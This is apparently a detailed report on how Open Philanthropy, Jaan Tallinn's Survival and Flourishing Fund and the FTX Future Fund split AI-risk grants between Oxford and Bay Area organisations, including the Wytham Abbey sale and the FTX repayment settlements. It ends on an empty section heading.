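On the Californian side, Lightcone's total is made up of two grants in September 2022, worth $4.5 million for two years of general support, and about $3 million in October 2023. More than two-fifths of CFAR's money was for SPARC, a summer program for students, and the rest was general support. BERI's total is small because most of the money Open Philanthropy filed under its name was for the groups BERI served. That includes $451,571 for a biosecurity group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which is on neither side.

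### Wytham Abbey

Nearly a quarter of Oxford's wide total is for Wytham Abbey, a large old house just outside Oxford that Effective Ventures bought to host conferences and workshops. Open Philanthropy supplied most of the money through two grants. According to Good Ventures, the grants total £17,324,697 (about $23.2 million) and cover the purchase, renovation and running costs. Open Philanthropy had put the total at £17.3 million in June 2023, so the later amendment added only about £25,000.

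The grants came with a plan for Open Philanthropy and Effective Ventures to review the venue's results. If other ways of holding events proved more cost-effective, Effective Ventures would sell the house and use the proceeds for its own operations. Max Daniel, who did most of Open Philanthropy's later evaluation, recommended ending the funding and selling the property. Effective Ventures made the final decision to sell.

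The sale closed on November 11, 2025, for £6 million, about a third of what Open Philanthropy had granted. Effective Ventures sold the house for less than it had paid, but the £11.3 million gap between the grants and the sale price also includes renovation and several years of events. One commenter on *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey* had argued against the sale, saying the house would either sell at a very large discount or stand empty for a long time. The commenter was right about the discount, as Effective Ventures preferred to take a lower price rather than wait for the market to recover.

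The sale does not reduce the grant total, because Effective Ventures did not plan to repay Open Philanthropy. It first said it would give the proceeds to other charities, then decided to keep some for its general costs. The £6 million is money that Open Philanthropy had already given, so treating the charities' share as new grants would count it twice.

The $23.2 million is almost $2.8 million more than all the awards to FHI combined. But the people who met at the house came from many places, so the $76.1 million figure, which excludes that amount, is more useful for most comparisons.

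### California's newer groups

Redwood Research, FAR.AI and the Alignment Research Center are Berkeley nonprofits that do technical AI safety research. MATS, also in Berkeley, trains new researchers by pairing them with experienced ones. Neither count includes these four groups, but they account for most of what Open Philanthropy has spent on AI risk work around Berkeley.

| Group | Awards | Total |
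|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | $9.4 million in 2021, $10.7 million in 2022, $36 million reported in 2026 | $56.1 million |
| FAR.AI | $1.2 million in 2022, $1.8 million in 2024, $35.3 million in 2025 | $38.3 million |
| MATS | $4.6 million in 2022, $1.2 million in 2023, $5.8 million in 2024, $0.7 million in 2025 | $12.3 million |
| Alignment Research Center | $1.5 million in 2022 | $1.5 million |
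| **Total** | | **$108.2 million** |

METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has no row of its own because it was still the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team when the center received its two grants in 2022.

The total is a minimum because the table omits some grants, such as an earlier award to MATS in November 2021. MATS's grants are also unusually hard to find, since only a third of the $12.3 million is listed under its own name. Open Philanthropy paid for some of its early programs through BERI and others through a charity called AI Safety Support. In 2024 it split the money for the sixth and seventh programs, listing $3,382,029 for MATS directly and $2,381,609 for AI Safety Support.

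FAR.AI grew the most suddenly. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* lists an Open Philanthropy grant of $28,675,000 over three years from September 2025, for more technical researchers, a fellowship program and a governance team. A second grant, of $6,650,000 over two years, was for events and outreach. FAR.AI's announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), is consistent with these figures. It also names several other supporters, but the two Open Philanthropy grants alone exceed $30 million.

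### When the balance moved

The next table assigns each award to the year in which Open Philanthropy made it, in millions of dollars.

| Year | Oxford, narrow | MIRI and CHAI | Newer Bay Area groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.1 | 6.1 | – |
| 2017 | 2.0 | 3.8 | – |
| 2018 | 15.8 | 0.2 | – |
| 2019 | – | 3.6 | – |
| 2020 | 3.7 | 7.7 | – |
| 2021 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 9.4 |
| 2022 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 18.0 |
| 2023 | 5.6 | – | 1.2 |
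| 2024 | 0.3 | – | 7.6 |
| 2025 | 5.4 | – | 36.0 |
| 2026 | – | – | 36.0 |
| Year unclear | 3.1 | 1.1 | – |

The Bay Area received more at first, because Open Philanthropy helped launch CHAI in 2016, before it had funded more than one post at FHI. Oxford overtook it in 2018 because of FHI's three-year award and GPI's first grant. MIRI and CHAI then received larger awards in 2020 and 2021 but little after that, while grants to GPI continued until October 2023.

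Money moved decisively toward California only when Open Philanthropy began to fund the newer groups. If the wide count includes those groups but leaves out Wytham Abbey, the two sides were roughly level at the end of 2020, with about $24 million for the Bay Area and between $23 million and $27 million for Oxford, depending on the dates of a few grants. A year later, after CHAI's renewal and Redwood's first grant, the Bay Area was ahead by at least $8 million. If Wytham Abbey is included, Oxford stays narrowly ahead until 2025, but its lead at the end of 2024 was under $4 million, and missing grants could reverse it.

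Counting each award in full in the year it was made exaggerates some of the jumps. Spread over three years, FHI's 2018 award was worth about $4.1 million a year, and CHAI's 2021 award comes to about $2.4 million a year through 2025. The change in 2025 remains after this adjustment. FAR.AI's two awards are worth about $12.9 million a year at first, compared with $1.4 million a year for the Oxford Martin initiative.

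Oxford also had fewer groups to fund after FHI and GPI closed, and no similar university group replaced them. The falling totals are therefore not evidence on their own that Open Philanthropy had come to prefer Californian research.

Most of the growth in funding went to neither Oxford nor the Bay Area. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, made 226 public AI safety grants in 2025, worth about $400 million. The Oxford and Bay Area grants identified for that year, including those for Berkeley's other AI projects, come to roughly $52 million, or about an eighth of that total. The largest grants of June 2025 included $25.6 million for BlueDot Impact, a training organization that started in Britain, and $8.3 million for the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington.

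### Grants in 2026

The bulletin forecasts that Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants will reach about $1 billion in 2026. Individual grants have also grown. Coefficient Giving reported in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that most of the grants above $20 million it has ever made to reduce catastrophic risks date from 2026.

Redwood's $36 million grant is the clearest Californian example. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, that the group was running on it. The date of the award is less certain than the amount, so part of the 2026 figure in the yearly table may belong to 2025.

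Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups and helps start new organizations, announced a two-year grant of $50 million, up from a $195,000 grant in June 2025. The largest grant went to Resolution, a new organization under the researcher Geoffrey Irving that works on rigorous methods for alignment. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million, of which $108 million is the base and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now.

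The rule for grants without a clear place of work excludes Kairos and Resolution from both sides' totals. Omitting Resolution matters a great deal because its $108 million base is larger than Oxford's wide count for the whole decade, including Wytham Abbey.

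## Counting the grants of Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Jaan Tallinn's giving to the older organizations favored California much more than Open Philanthropy's did. Between 2019 and 2026, he and a few other donors awarded about $1.3 million to research groups in Oxford and about $3.9 million to MIRI and CHAI through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. By the wide count, Oxford received $6.6 million and the Bay Area $19.1 million. These totals exclude matching pledges, which would add up to $1.4 million for Oxford and $2.8 million for the Bay Area.

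### Tallinn's channels

Tallinn gave to AI risk groups for years before the fund existed. Kahn (2020) wrote in *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity* that Tallinn had arguably done more about the threat than any other technology investor, and MIRI was among the groups he supported. He later gave through BERI, which made grants with his money until other bodies took over that work in 2019. The fund's public list begins in the third quarter of that year, so the totals here exclude his earlier gifts to MIRI, FHI and others. The omission probably matters most for MIRI, which had been raising money since 2000.

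Tallinn also gives outside the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, he was one of several philanthropists who joined Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in supporting the AI Safety Fund, which has over $10 million for research. The announcement does not give his share. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's website reports that he has also promised at least $5 million toward a prize for starting a system in which AI companies inspect one another's security. Neither commitment is in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant list.

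For each year from 2020 to 2024, Tallinn pledged to give 20,000 times the year's lowest price of one ether, a cryptocurrency. *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2022) reports that the lowest price in 2021 was $718.11, which made the commitment $14.4 million, and that he gave $22 million. In 2024 the lowest price was $2,100, which raised the commitment to $42 million. He gave $51 million that year and spent another $2 million on overheads and grantmaking software.

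Most of that $51 million is also in the fund's list: $19.9 million in the main round, $2.7 million in a round for secure computer hardware, and $16.6 million from the Initiative Committee, which makes grants without waiting for applications. Adding the list's $39.2 million to his own figure would count that money twice and give a total of about $90 million. The same mistake for 2021 would turn $22 million into about $40 million, because $18.4 million of his giving that year is in the fund's list.

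The overlap in 2024 is probably close to complete. Tallinn's report of his giving for early 2025 left out 2024 grants that were slow to go out, so he seems to count a grant in the year it was decided rather than the year it was paid. His own figure can add at most the remaining $12 million or so to the fund's for 2024. His overview does not divide that amount by recipient, so this section cannot assign it to either side of the Atlantic.

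### Rows with pledges and advances

The Survival and Flourishing Fund began making matching pledges in 2025, under rules described in its *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*. An applicant for a pledge proposes a matching rate, a deadline, an amount to raise from others and, optionally, a basic sum to receive unconditionally. In the fund's example, an applicant asks for $35,000 unconditionally and a match of $2 for every $1 it raises. If the round recommends $100,000, the applicant gets a grant of $35,000 and a pledge of $65,000. It has to raise $32,500 from other donors to collect the whole pledge.

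Small organizations can have trouble collecting even a small pledge. The fund pays only when it owes a recipient at least $10,000 in matching money for a quarter. Modeling Cooperation, a small research project with a pledge of up to $26,000 at one to one, told its supporters that it would get no matching money until it had raised $10,000. The donor, not the fund, makes the pledges, and they are not legally binding.

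Applicants can decline, but those who accept a pledge get more weight in the fund's calculations. Tallinn called the arrangement an experiment to encourage applicants to raise money more widely, because competition for the fund's money had become intense. The fund also hopes the arrangement will make recipients more independent.

A pledge may do less for independence than the fund hopes. Foundations count as outside donors, so in 2025 a new grant from Open Philanthropy could have released Tallinn's money, and the recipient would still have depended on the same two donors. The fund does not count money that comes directly or indirectly from a donor in the round, and Moskovitz became a donor in 2026. If the rule still applies, his personal gifts no longer release a pledge, and Open Philanthropy's grants may not either.

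The list also includes advances, which the fund calls speculation grants. It makes them before a round ends so that applicants can have some money early. It normally subtracts the advance from the final award. If the advance is larger than the award, the recipient keeps the full advance, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

When an advance exceeds the final recommendation, the list is inconsistent about which figure it uses. In 2024, Nick Bostrom's Macrostrategy Research Initiative had an advance of $170,000 and a final recommendation of $154,000, and the list uses the advance. In 2025, it had an advance of $80,000 and a recommendation of $60,000, but the list uses the recommendation. If the 2024 rule still applied in 2025, Oxford's total is $20,000 too low.

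The list marks all $1,607,000 of MIRI's 2025 entry as a matching pledge, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund originally announced it as a $1,392,000 pledge and a $215,000 advance. Advances are usually unconditional, but the same announcement has a category for advances that the fund would pay only if the recipient raised matching money. MIRI's $215,000 probably belongs there, so the whole sum stays in the pledge column. Lightcone's entry for the same year has a similar discrepancy of $150,000.

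### What is missing from the list

Some recommendations never become grants. The fund warns that Tallinn may drop those that are difficult or slow to arrange, and this seems to have happened to one for GPI. An early version of the 2024 results included $252,000 for GPI, to be paid directly to the university, but the current announcement and the fund's list both omit it. GPI closed in the summer of 2025, so the money was probably never paid, and the totals here exclude it.

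The list is also short by about $1.1 million for the last quarter of 2019. Its entries for that round add up to $920,000, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* gives a total of $2.01 million. If some of the difference went to Oxford or the Bay Area, the totals for that region are too low.

A larger omission dates from the second half of 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund announced $21.29 million for that round, including $9.62 million organized by a separate program, Lightspeed Grants. It explained that Tallinn was the largest donor in both programs and that they had similar applicants. He asked for the announcement to include the Lightspeed grants, but they are not in the list. Relying on the list alone leaves out the Lightspeed grants, while adding Lightspeed's own records to the announced total would count those grants twice.

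### Oxford

| Recipient | Grants | Matching pledges |
|---|---|---|
| FHI, including GovAI before it left | $1,023,000 | – |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | $311,000 | – |
| **Narrow total** | **$1,334,000** | **–** |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | $2,357,000 | $445,000 |
| GovAI after it left FHI | $1,324,000 | $970,000 |
| 80,000 Hours | $712,000 | – |
| CEA | $534,000 | – |
| Macrostrategy Research Initiative | $230,000 | – |
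| Forethought | $103,000 | – |
| **Wide total without Wytham Abbey** | **$6,594,000** | **$1,415,000** |
| Wytham Abbey | $76,000 | – |
| **Wide total with Wytham Abbey** | **$6,670,000** | **$1,415,000** |

The narrow total depends heavily on the rule that excludes independent research groups. Including the China lab, Bostrom's group and Forethought would triple it to $4.0 million, or raise it to almost $4.5 million with their pledges. The rule made little difference to Open Philanthropy's total for Oxford research, because most of its money went to groups inside the university. The fund's donors gave a much larger share of their Oxford money to groups outside the university.

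FHI's total of $1,023,000 is about a twentieth of what Open Philanthropy awarded the institute. The largest part is the $478,000 that went through BERI in early 2021. The total also includes $10,000 from Jed McCaleb for the Future of Humanity Foundation, on the assumption that the foundation existed to support FHI. Leaving out this grant would lower the total by 1%. FHI's last entry dates from the first half of 2021, almost three years before the institute closed.

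GovAI's support is mostly recent and partly conditional. In 2025 it received $60,000 in ordinary funding and $696,000 in pledges. In 2026 ordinary funding rose to $552,000 and pledges fell to $274,000. Reporting the 2025 total as $756,000 would overstate what GovAI could count on by a factor of more than twelve.

The wide total leaves out $3,483,000 for two regranting funds run by CEA's EA Funds, with $2,784,000 going to the Long-Term Future Fund and $699,000 to the EA Infrastructure Fund. Both passed the money on to others, many of them outside Oxford. Including it would bring the wide total, with Wytham Abbey and all pledges, to $11.6 million, but any of it that reached MIRI, for example, would then count as Oxford's. The total also excludes grants to groups elsewhere in Britain that used CEA as a receiving charity, including $2.8 million to the Alpenglow Group.

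### The Bay Area

| Recipient | Grants | Matching pledges |
|---|---|---|
| CHAI, including grants for Andrew Critch's work there | $2,974,000 | – |
| MIRI | $937,000 | $1,607,000 |
| **Narrow total** | **$3,911,000** | **$1,607,000** |
| LessWrong and Lightcone | $12,051,500 | $1,143,000 |
| CFAR | $2,176,000 | – |
| BERI | $982,000 | – |
| **Wide total** | **$19,120,500** | **$2,750,000** |

Lightcone and LessWrong received more than all the Oxford groups combined. Even without Moskovitz's 2026 contribution, Lightcone is also the only one of the five Bay Area organizations that got more through the fund than from Open Philanthropy, which awarded it $7.5 million. Lightcone's largest award from Tallinn alone was $1,733,000, in the first half of 2023. In 2024 it received $513,500 from the main round and $1.9 million from the Initiative Committee, including $200,000 for hardware prototypes.

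CHAI's total includes $898,000 granted in the first half of 2021 for the work of Critch, the fund's founder. Without that grant, CHAI's total would be about $2.1 million, a tenth of what Open Philanthropy awarded it. The narrow count again leaves out other work at Berkeley, which received about $1.4 million through the fund, with the largest share going to the university's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. Including those projects would widen California's lead, whereas it narrowed Oxford's lead in the count of Open Philanthropy's grants.

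MIRI received surprisingly little in unconditional grants given Tallinn's long association with it: $883,000 in 2020, nothing for the next three years and $54,000 in 2024. A search by receiving charity would give a much higher figure, because MIRI also accepted a larger sum, $1,671,000, on behalf of AI Impacts, a separate project that studies the future of AI.

The newer groups around Berkeley got $15.8 million in unconditional grants:

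| Group | Grants |
|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center and METR, once its evaluation team | $6.7 million |
| FAR.AI | $5.4 million |
| Redwood Research | $2.4 million |
| MATS, excluding its London branch | $1.3 million |

The fund's donors together gave somewhat less to the newer groups than to the older Bay Area organizations, whereas Open Philanthropy gave the newer groups more than twice as much. Tallinn himself gave almost equally to both, about $15.0 million to the newer groups and $14.9 million to the older ones, including grants from the fund's own account. He gave much more to the newer groups in 2022 ($4.0 million to $1.6 million) and 2023 ($8.2 million to $2.8 million).

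All the fund's rounds since 2019 and the Initiative Committee's grants total about $227 million, including Lightspeed's share and the pledges. Oxford and the older Bay Area organizations account for only about 13% of that, counted the same way. Much of the rest went to groups in Washington, Prague, London, Singapore and elsewhere, and some went to work on pandemics, human longevity or the charter city movement.

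### The two sides year by year

This table covers the wide count in millions of dollars, without pledges or Wytham Abbey. Each grant belongs to the year of its round.

| Year | Oxford | Bay Area |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 2020 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| 2021 | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| 2022 | 0.01 | 1.6 |
| 2023 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| 2025 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 2026 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Oxford's total fell to $10,000 in 2022, from a single entry for the newly listed China lab. The Bay Area also received less that year, though the fund as a whole distributed about as much as in 2021.

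Oxford was ahead only in 2025, and only if pledges are left out. With pledges included, the Bay Area would have had $2.9 million and Oxford $2.1 million. If the fund paid its pledge to MIRI in full and no others, the Bay Area would have received twice as much as Oxford that year. The list does not show which pledges the fund has paid, so it is uncertain which received more in 2025.

### Whose money it was

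Before 2026, nearly all the grants for these organizations came from Tallinn, though the list names several sources.

| Source | Oxford | Bay Area |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $4,364,000 | $13,896,500 |
| The fund's own account | $440,000 | $1,042,000 |
| Dustin Moskovitz, 2026 only | $1,246,000 | $3,339,000 |
| Jed McCaleb | $74,000 | $343,000 |
| Future of Life Institute | $252,000 | – |
| Survival and Flourishing .Org | $218,000 | – |
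| Casey and Family Foundation | – | $500,000 |
| **Total** | **$6,594,000** | **$19,120,500** |

The fund's own account began with Tallinn's money, which came through BERI, so its grants belong with his. Including them, his share is 73% for Oxford and 78% for the Bay Area. By the end of 2020, the fund had granted about $2.9 million from this account to all recipients, more than the roughly $2 million it started with. Someone must have added money, most likely Tallinn.

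According to the EA Forum's *Survival and Flourishing*, Survival and Flourishing .Org was a sister organization of the fund. Its only entry here was for FHI's Research Scholars Programme. Tallinn was probably the original donor again, but the list does not confirm this, so the money has its own row.

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, received $640,000 through the fund in 2019 and 2020. In 2023 it paid $252,000 of a $253,000 grant to the China lab, and Tallinn paid the other $1,000. Because the institute had other donors, it would be a mistake to count its contribution as a regrant of Tallinn's money without evidence that he had supplied it.

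### Moskovitz joins the 2026 round

When the 2026 round opened, the Survival and Flourishing Fund named only one donor, Tallinn. The fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million across a main round and three smaller themed rounds, with $14 million to $28 million in the main round. The main round alone came to $63.64 million. The list does not yet include grants from the themed rounds, so the 2026 total may still rise.

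The list has 115 entries for the main round, of which 70 name "Jaan Tallinn & Dustin Moskovitz" and 45 name Tallinn alone. The shared entries have two amounts, such as "$37,000 and $166,000", which are not labeled by donor. The order of the names suggests that Tallinn's amount comes first.

The matching pledges support that reading. Many of the shared entries include a pledge, and it is always attached to the first amount. Tallinn was certainly making pledges, since they are also common in the entries that name only him, while Moskovitz has no entries of his own. The first amount is therefore almost certainly Tallinn's. If the order were reversed, most of the 2026 money for Lightcone and the China lab would be Tallinn's instead of Moskovitz's.

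On this reading, Tallinn gave $25.1 million and pledged another $9.0 million, and Moskovitz gave $29.0 million. These total $63.1 million, $0.5 million less than the announced total. Advances that exceeded the final awards added $590,000 to the total in 2025 and could explain the gap.

Almost all the growth since 2025 came from Moskovitz, without whose money the main round would have been no larger than the previous one. Tallinn's grants and pledges total $34.1 million for 2026, compared with $34.3 million for 2025, and the split between grants and pledges was about the same in both years.

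| Recipient in 2026 | Tallinn, grants | Tallinn, pledges | Moskovitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford China Policy Lab | $149,000 | $206,000 | $1,246,000 |
| GovAI | $552,000 | $274,000 | – |
| CEA | $12,000 | – | – |
| **Oxford, wide count** | **$713,000** | **$480,000** | **$1,246,000** |
| Lightcone | $178,000 | $493,000 | $3,011,000 |
| BERI | $221,000 | – | $328,000 |
| CFAR | $5,000 | – | – |
| **Bay Area, wide count** | **$404,000** | **$493,000** | **$3,339,000** |

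Moskovitz supplied 64% of Oxford's unconditional money in the round and 89% of the Bay Area's. Tallinn's own grants to the organizations in the wide count came to $1.1 million, less than a twentieth of what he gave. Some of his contributions to shared grants were very small. A longevity research foundation, for example, received $1,000 from him in ordinary funding and $1,168,000 from Moskovitz.

The entries list Moskovitz himself, not Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures, and don't show which legal entity paid. If one of those two paid, the same grants could also appear in its records. The Open Philanthropy grants counted so far include no 2026 awards to Lightcone or the China lab, so the $4.6 million that Moskovitz gave the two sides through the fund is added to those totals.

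Separating the two donors will probably become harder. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes a new fund called Lightcone Commons, which uses the same evaluation process and plans four rounds a year. Its first money comes from Tallinn, Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and others. Since Tallinn has given $2.8 million to the Long-Term Future Fund, his money could reach Lightcone Commons both directly and through that fund.

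## Counting the FTX Future Fund's grants

By the wide count, the FTX Future Fund's public list of grants includes $14.6 million for Oxford and $2.1 million for the Bay Area, a ratio of seven to one. FTX's bankruptcy reversed that balance. Effective Ventures, the legal home of CEA, repaid everything it had received from FTX in 2022, while Lightcone repaid a little under half. After these settlements, about $2.2 million remains on the Bay Area side and at most $7,500 on Oxford's.

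### What the public list covers

By mid-2022, a few months after it opened, the fund reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. It labeled 76 of them, worth about $20 million, as artificial intelligence. It put more into effective altruism ($34 million) and into biological risks and recovery from catastrophes ($30 million). Coinlive's *FTX Seeks to Recoup Sam Bankman-Fried’s Charitable Donations* gives a total of over $160 million by September. The fund had expected to approve another $25 million soon after its mid-2022 report, which would explain most of the increase.

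The surviving list has 112 entries worth $91,262,680, or 69% of the $132 million. Every entry is dated July 27, 2022. That is probably the day someone copied the list, so the date doesn't show when the fund made each grant.

| Type of award | Fund's own total | Public list | Share of value listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrants | 168 worth $31 million | 46 worth $14.5 million | 47% |
| Open applications and staff choices | 94 worth $100 million | 66 worth $76.8 million | 77% |
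| **All** | **262 worth $132 million** | **112 worth $91.3 million** | **69%** |

The fund rounded its figures, so they do not add up exactly. Coverage is worst for the regrants, which outsiders made with budgets from the fund. Of the 168 regrants, 110 were below $50,000.

Judging by their descriptions, 32 of the listed entries are for AI, totaling $12.4 million. That is nearly $8 million less than the fund's own figure. Most of the difference seems to come from one AI grant of about $5 million, which the fund's staff chose and which matches no entry on the list. If the recipient was MIRI or CHAI, the Bay Area's narrow total would rise from zero to about $5 million.

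Seven of the entries, worth $18 million, are investments in companies. The largest is $10 million for Helix Nano to test a Covid-19 vaccine. Without these investments, the list totals $73.3 million in grants.

### Oxford and the Bay Area on the list

| Recipient | Listed amount |
|---|---|
| FHI, for a visiting student | $7,500 |
| **Oxford, narrow count** | **$7,500** |
| CEA | $13,940,000 |
| Giving What We Can | $700,000 |
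| **Oxford, wide count** | **$14,647,500** |
| MIRI and CHAI | – |
| **Bay Area, narrow count** | **–** |
| Lightcone | $2,000,000 |
| BERI | $100,000 |
| **Bay Area, wide count** | **$2,100,000** |

The list has no direct grant to FHI or GPI. The $7,500 grant was for a student to spend a summer at FHI studying economic growth and existential risk. Two researchers at Cambridge University received $540,000 between them.

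The two counts differ most for the Future Fund. The narrow count is 59% of Oxford's wide total for Open Philanthropy, excluding Wytham Abbey, and 20% for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but only about 0.05% for the Future Fund. The fund was a large donor to Oxford by the wide count, but it gave Oxford's research institutes almost nothing. CEA's grant was for conferences, student groups and websites, which served people in many countries.

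The list omits 31% of the money, so FHI or GPI may have received grants that do not appear on it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), for example, received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation, the fund's parent body, according to ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022), but that grant is not on the list.

Several large entries belong in neither count. The largest on the list is $15 million for Longview Philanthropy, the British grantmaker that advised Ben Delo, to pass on to others. With CEA's grant, that makes $28.9 million for two British organizations, almost a third of the list's total value. In California, $5 million was for Ought, which was building an AI research assistant called Elicit to test how people could supervise more capable systems. Grants to two UC Berkeley professors, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine, total $1.4 million for AI safety projects. The narrow count leaves them out because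 the entries name the university, not CHAI.

Adding Ought and the two professors brings the Bay Area to $8.5 million, still well behind Oxford's wide total. But the Bay Area was far ahead in AI grants alone. Ought, Dragan and Levine received just over half of the $12.4 million in listed AI grants, and the Oxford institutes received none.

Since the fund's money came from the Bahamas, CEA's grant crossed the Atlantic and Lightcone's did not.

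### Unpaid grants and recovery claims

FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, and the fund's staff resigned the same day. Some university researchers never received the money the fund had promised them, and others tried to repay their grants before anyone could order them to, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report (ABI, 2023).

FTX's bankruptcy estate, which gathers the failed company's assets for its creditors, then set out to recover the gifts. American law lets an estate reclaim some of the money an insolvent company gave away, on the reasoning that it should have gone to creditors. A charity can face such a claim even after spending the gift as the donor intended.

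FTX and its affiliates had made more than 1,200 charitable donations. By spring 2024 the estate had collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without going to court, according to Open Philanthropy's *FTX Examiner Report*, in which its lawyers summarized an independent review. The estate pursued the largest gifts first and concluded that the smallest would cost more to recover than they were worth. The $7,500 for the student at FHI may have been too small to pursue, though Open Philanthropy knew of many demands sent to recipients of less than $50,000.

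### Effective Ventures repays everything from 2022

The two Effective Ventures charities, one British and one American, settled with the estate in late 2023. They paid it $26,786,503, the full amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, according to Effective Ventures' *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV*. The British charity paid $4,246,503 of this, according to the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024). That leaves $22,540,000 for the American charity, which matches the court filing for its settlement.

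The British charity still held £3.3 million and $300,000 of FTX's money at the time of the bankruptcy. Its trustees set the money aside, and the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, found that they had acted quickly and properly to protect it.

The American payment was for several projects. In a discussion started by Oliver Habryka, the head of Lightcone, a reader who went through the filing reported that most of the money had been for CEA and Longview. The Atlas Fellowship, a scholarship program for high school students, accounted for $2.5 million, and Giving What We Can and the Long-Term Future Fund for about $750,000 each. Much of the $26.8 million was never meant for Oxford, so it would be wrong to count the whole sum as Oxford money that was returned.

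These figures also show how far the list can differ from what the fund paid. The list shows $5 million for Atlas, twice what reached the fellowship through Effective Ventures. It shows $28.9 million for CEA and Longview, but at most about $22.8 million of that can have passed through the two charities, even if all of the British charity's money was for these two projects. The fund either never paid the other $6 million or paid it to Longview by another route.

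CEA did not have to pay for the settlement from its own budget. According to Effective Ventures, all the money came either from FTX's original gifts or from funds that another donor had agreed could go toward the settlement. Habryka guessed the donor was Open Philanthropy, but Effective Ventures did not name them. If the guess is right, some of what Open Philanthropy gave Effective Ventures may have gone to FTX's creditors instead of work in Oxford.

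The American charity kept about $2.7 million it had received in 2018 and 2019, because the estate dropped its claim to that sum in the settlement. Those gifts came years before the Future Fund opened, so they are not in its totals.

### Lightcone and CFAR settle for less

Lightcone was legally a project of CFAR in 2022, so FTX paid CFAR. The list shows $2 million for Lightcone, but Habryka put its FTX grants at around $4 million. Lightcone had spent nearly all of this by the time FTX collapsed, mostly on offices and on running LessWrong and a related forum.

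Lightcone first offered the estate about $700,000 out of its roughly $900,000 in cash and other assets. Habryka says the estate refused without making a counteroffer. On May 13, 2024, FTX and four related companies sued CFAR, Lightcone and the company that owned Lightcone's Berkeley property, according to the docket in PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024).

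The plaintiffs sought $4.9 million in transfers. They also complained about a $1 million deposit that FTX had paid toward the purchase of the Rose Garden Inn, a Berkeley hotel that Lightcone turned into a conference venue. Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* (2024) describes the deposit as separate from the $4.9 million. The deposit is more likely part of that total, because subtracting it leaves $3.9 million, very close to Habryka's figure for the grants.

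The deposit should stay out of Lightcone's total. The sale closed on November 4, 2022, a week before the bankruptcy, and the escrow company holding the deposit could no longer find anyone at FTX to take it back. Habryka said that Lightcone had never owned the money. FTX had approved a further $1.5 million for Lightcone in October 2022, but that doesn't show the money was paid.

The two sides settled later in 2024 for $1.7 million, or about 44% of the $3.9 million FTX gave. Lightcone Infrastructure's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a fundraising appeal from the end of that year, describes the lawsuit as over. Legal fees cost another 15% of the grants, or about $0.6 million. CFAR was the legal recipient of the grants, so the settlement presumably covers CFAR too.

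Both settlements should still stand in 2026. Effective Ventures expected its agreement to resolve matters with the estate permanently, and Lightcone was already making plans it had put off because of the lawsuit.

### The totals after the settlements

BERI announced that it had returned all its FTX money after its own settlement talks, so its $100,000 also drops out. The Alignment Research Center, which is in neither count, returned its $1.25 million in 2024, minus legal and administrative costs.

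| Recipient | Listed | Received | Repaid | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI, for a visiting student | $7,500 | Uncertain | Uncertain | $7,500 at most |
| CEA and Giving What We Can | $14,640,000 | Part of $26.8 million | All | – |
| **Oxford, wide count** | **$14,647,500** | | | **$7,500 at most** |
| Lightcone | $2,000,000 | About $3.9 million | $1.7 million | About $2.2 million |
| BERI | $100,000 | Uncertain | All | – |
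| **Bay Area, wide count** | **$2,100,000** | | | **About $2.2 million** |

The last column is the right one for working out who ultimately paid for what. It is less useful for describing 2022, when CEA and Lightcone were making plans with FTX's money and had no reason to expect to have to repay it. The table does not include Ought or the two Berkeley professors. Their $6.4 million is best treated as a commitment, since the list does not show payments or repayments.

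Lightcone's remaining $2.2 million is larger than its original entry on the list only because the list omitted about half of its grants. Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's parent organization provided the $1.7 million for Lightcone's settlement, after Open Philanthropy had declined to give it money for repaying FTX.

Tallinn's payment is probably already in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list. Excluding the money for hardware prototypes, the Initiative Committee's 2024 grants to Lightcone total $1.7 million, the same amount as the settlement. If it is the same money, about a seventh of the $12.1 million that Lightcone received through the Survival and Flourishing Fund went to FTX's creditors. Subtracting the settlement from FTX's grants and leaving Tallinn's payment in his total counts the money only once.

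A smaller risk of double counting remains. Tallinn treated the payment partly as an advance and planned to withhold half of any later grants to Lightcone until the deductions reached $1.29 million. If the Survival and Flourishing Fund's entries for 2025 and 2026 show the grants before these deductions, they overstate the new money Lightcone received by up to $1.29 million.

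## Tracing money through intermediary charities, including from Oxford to California

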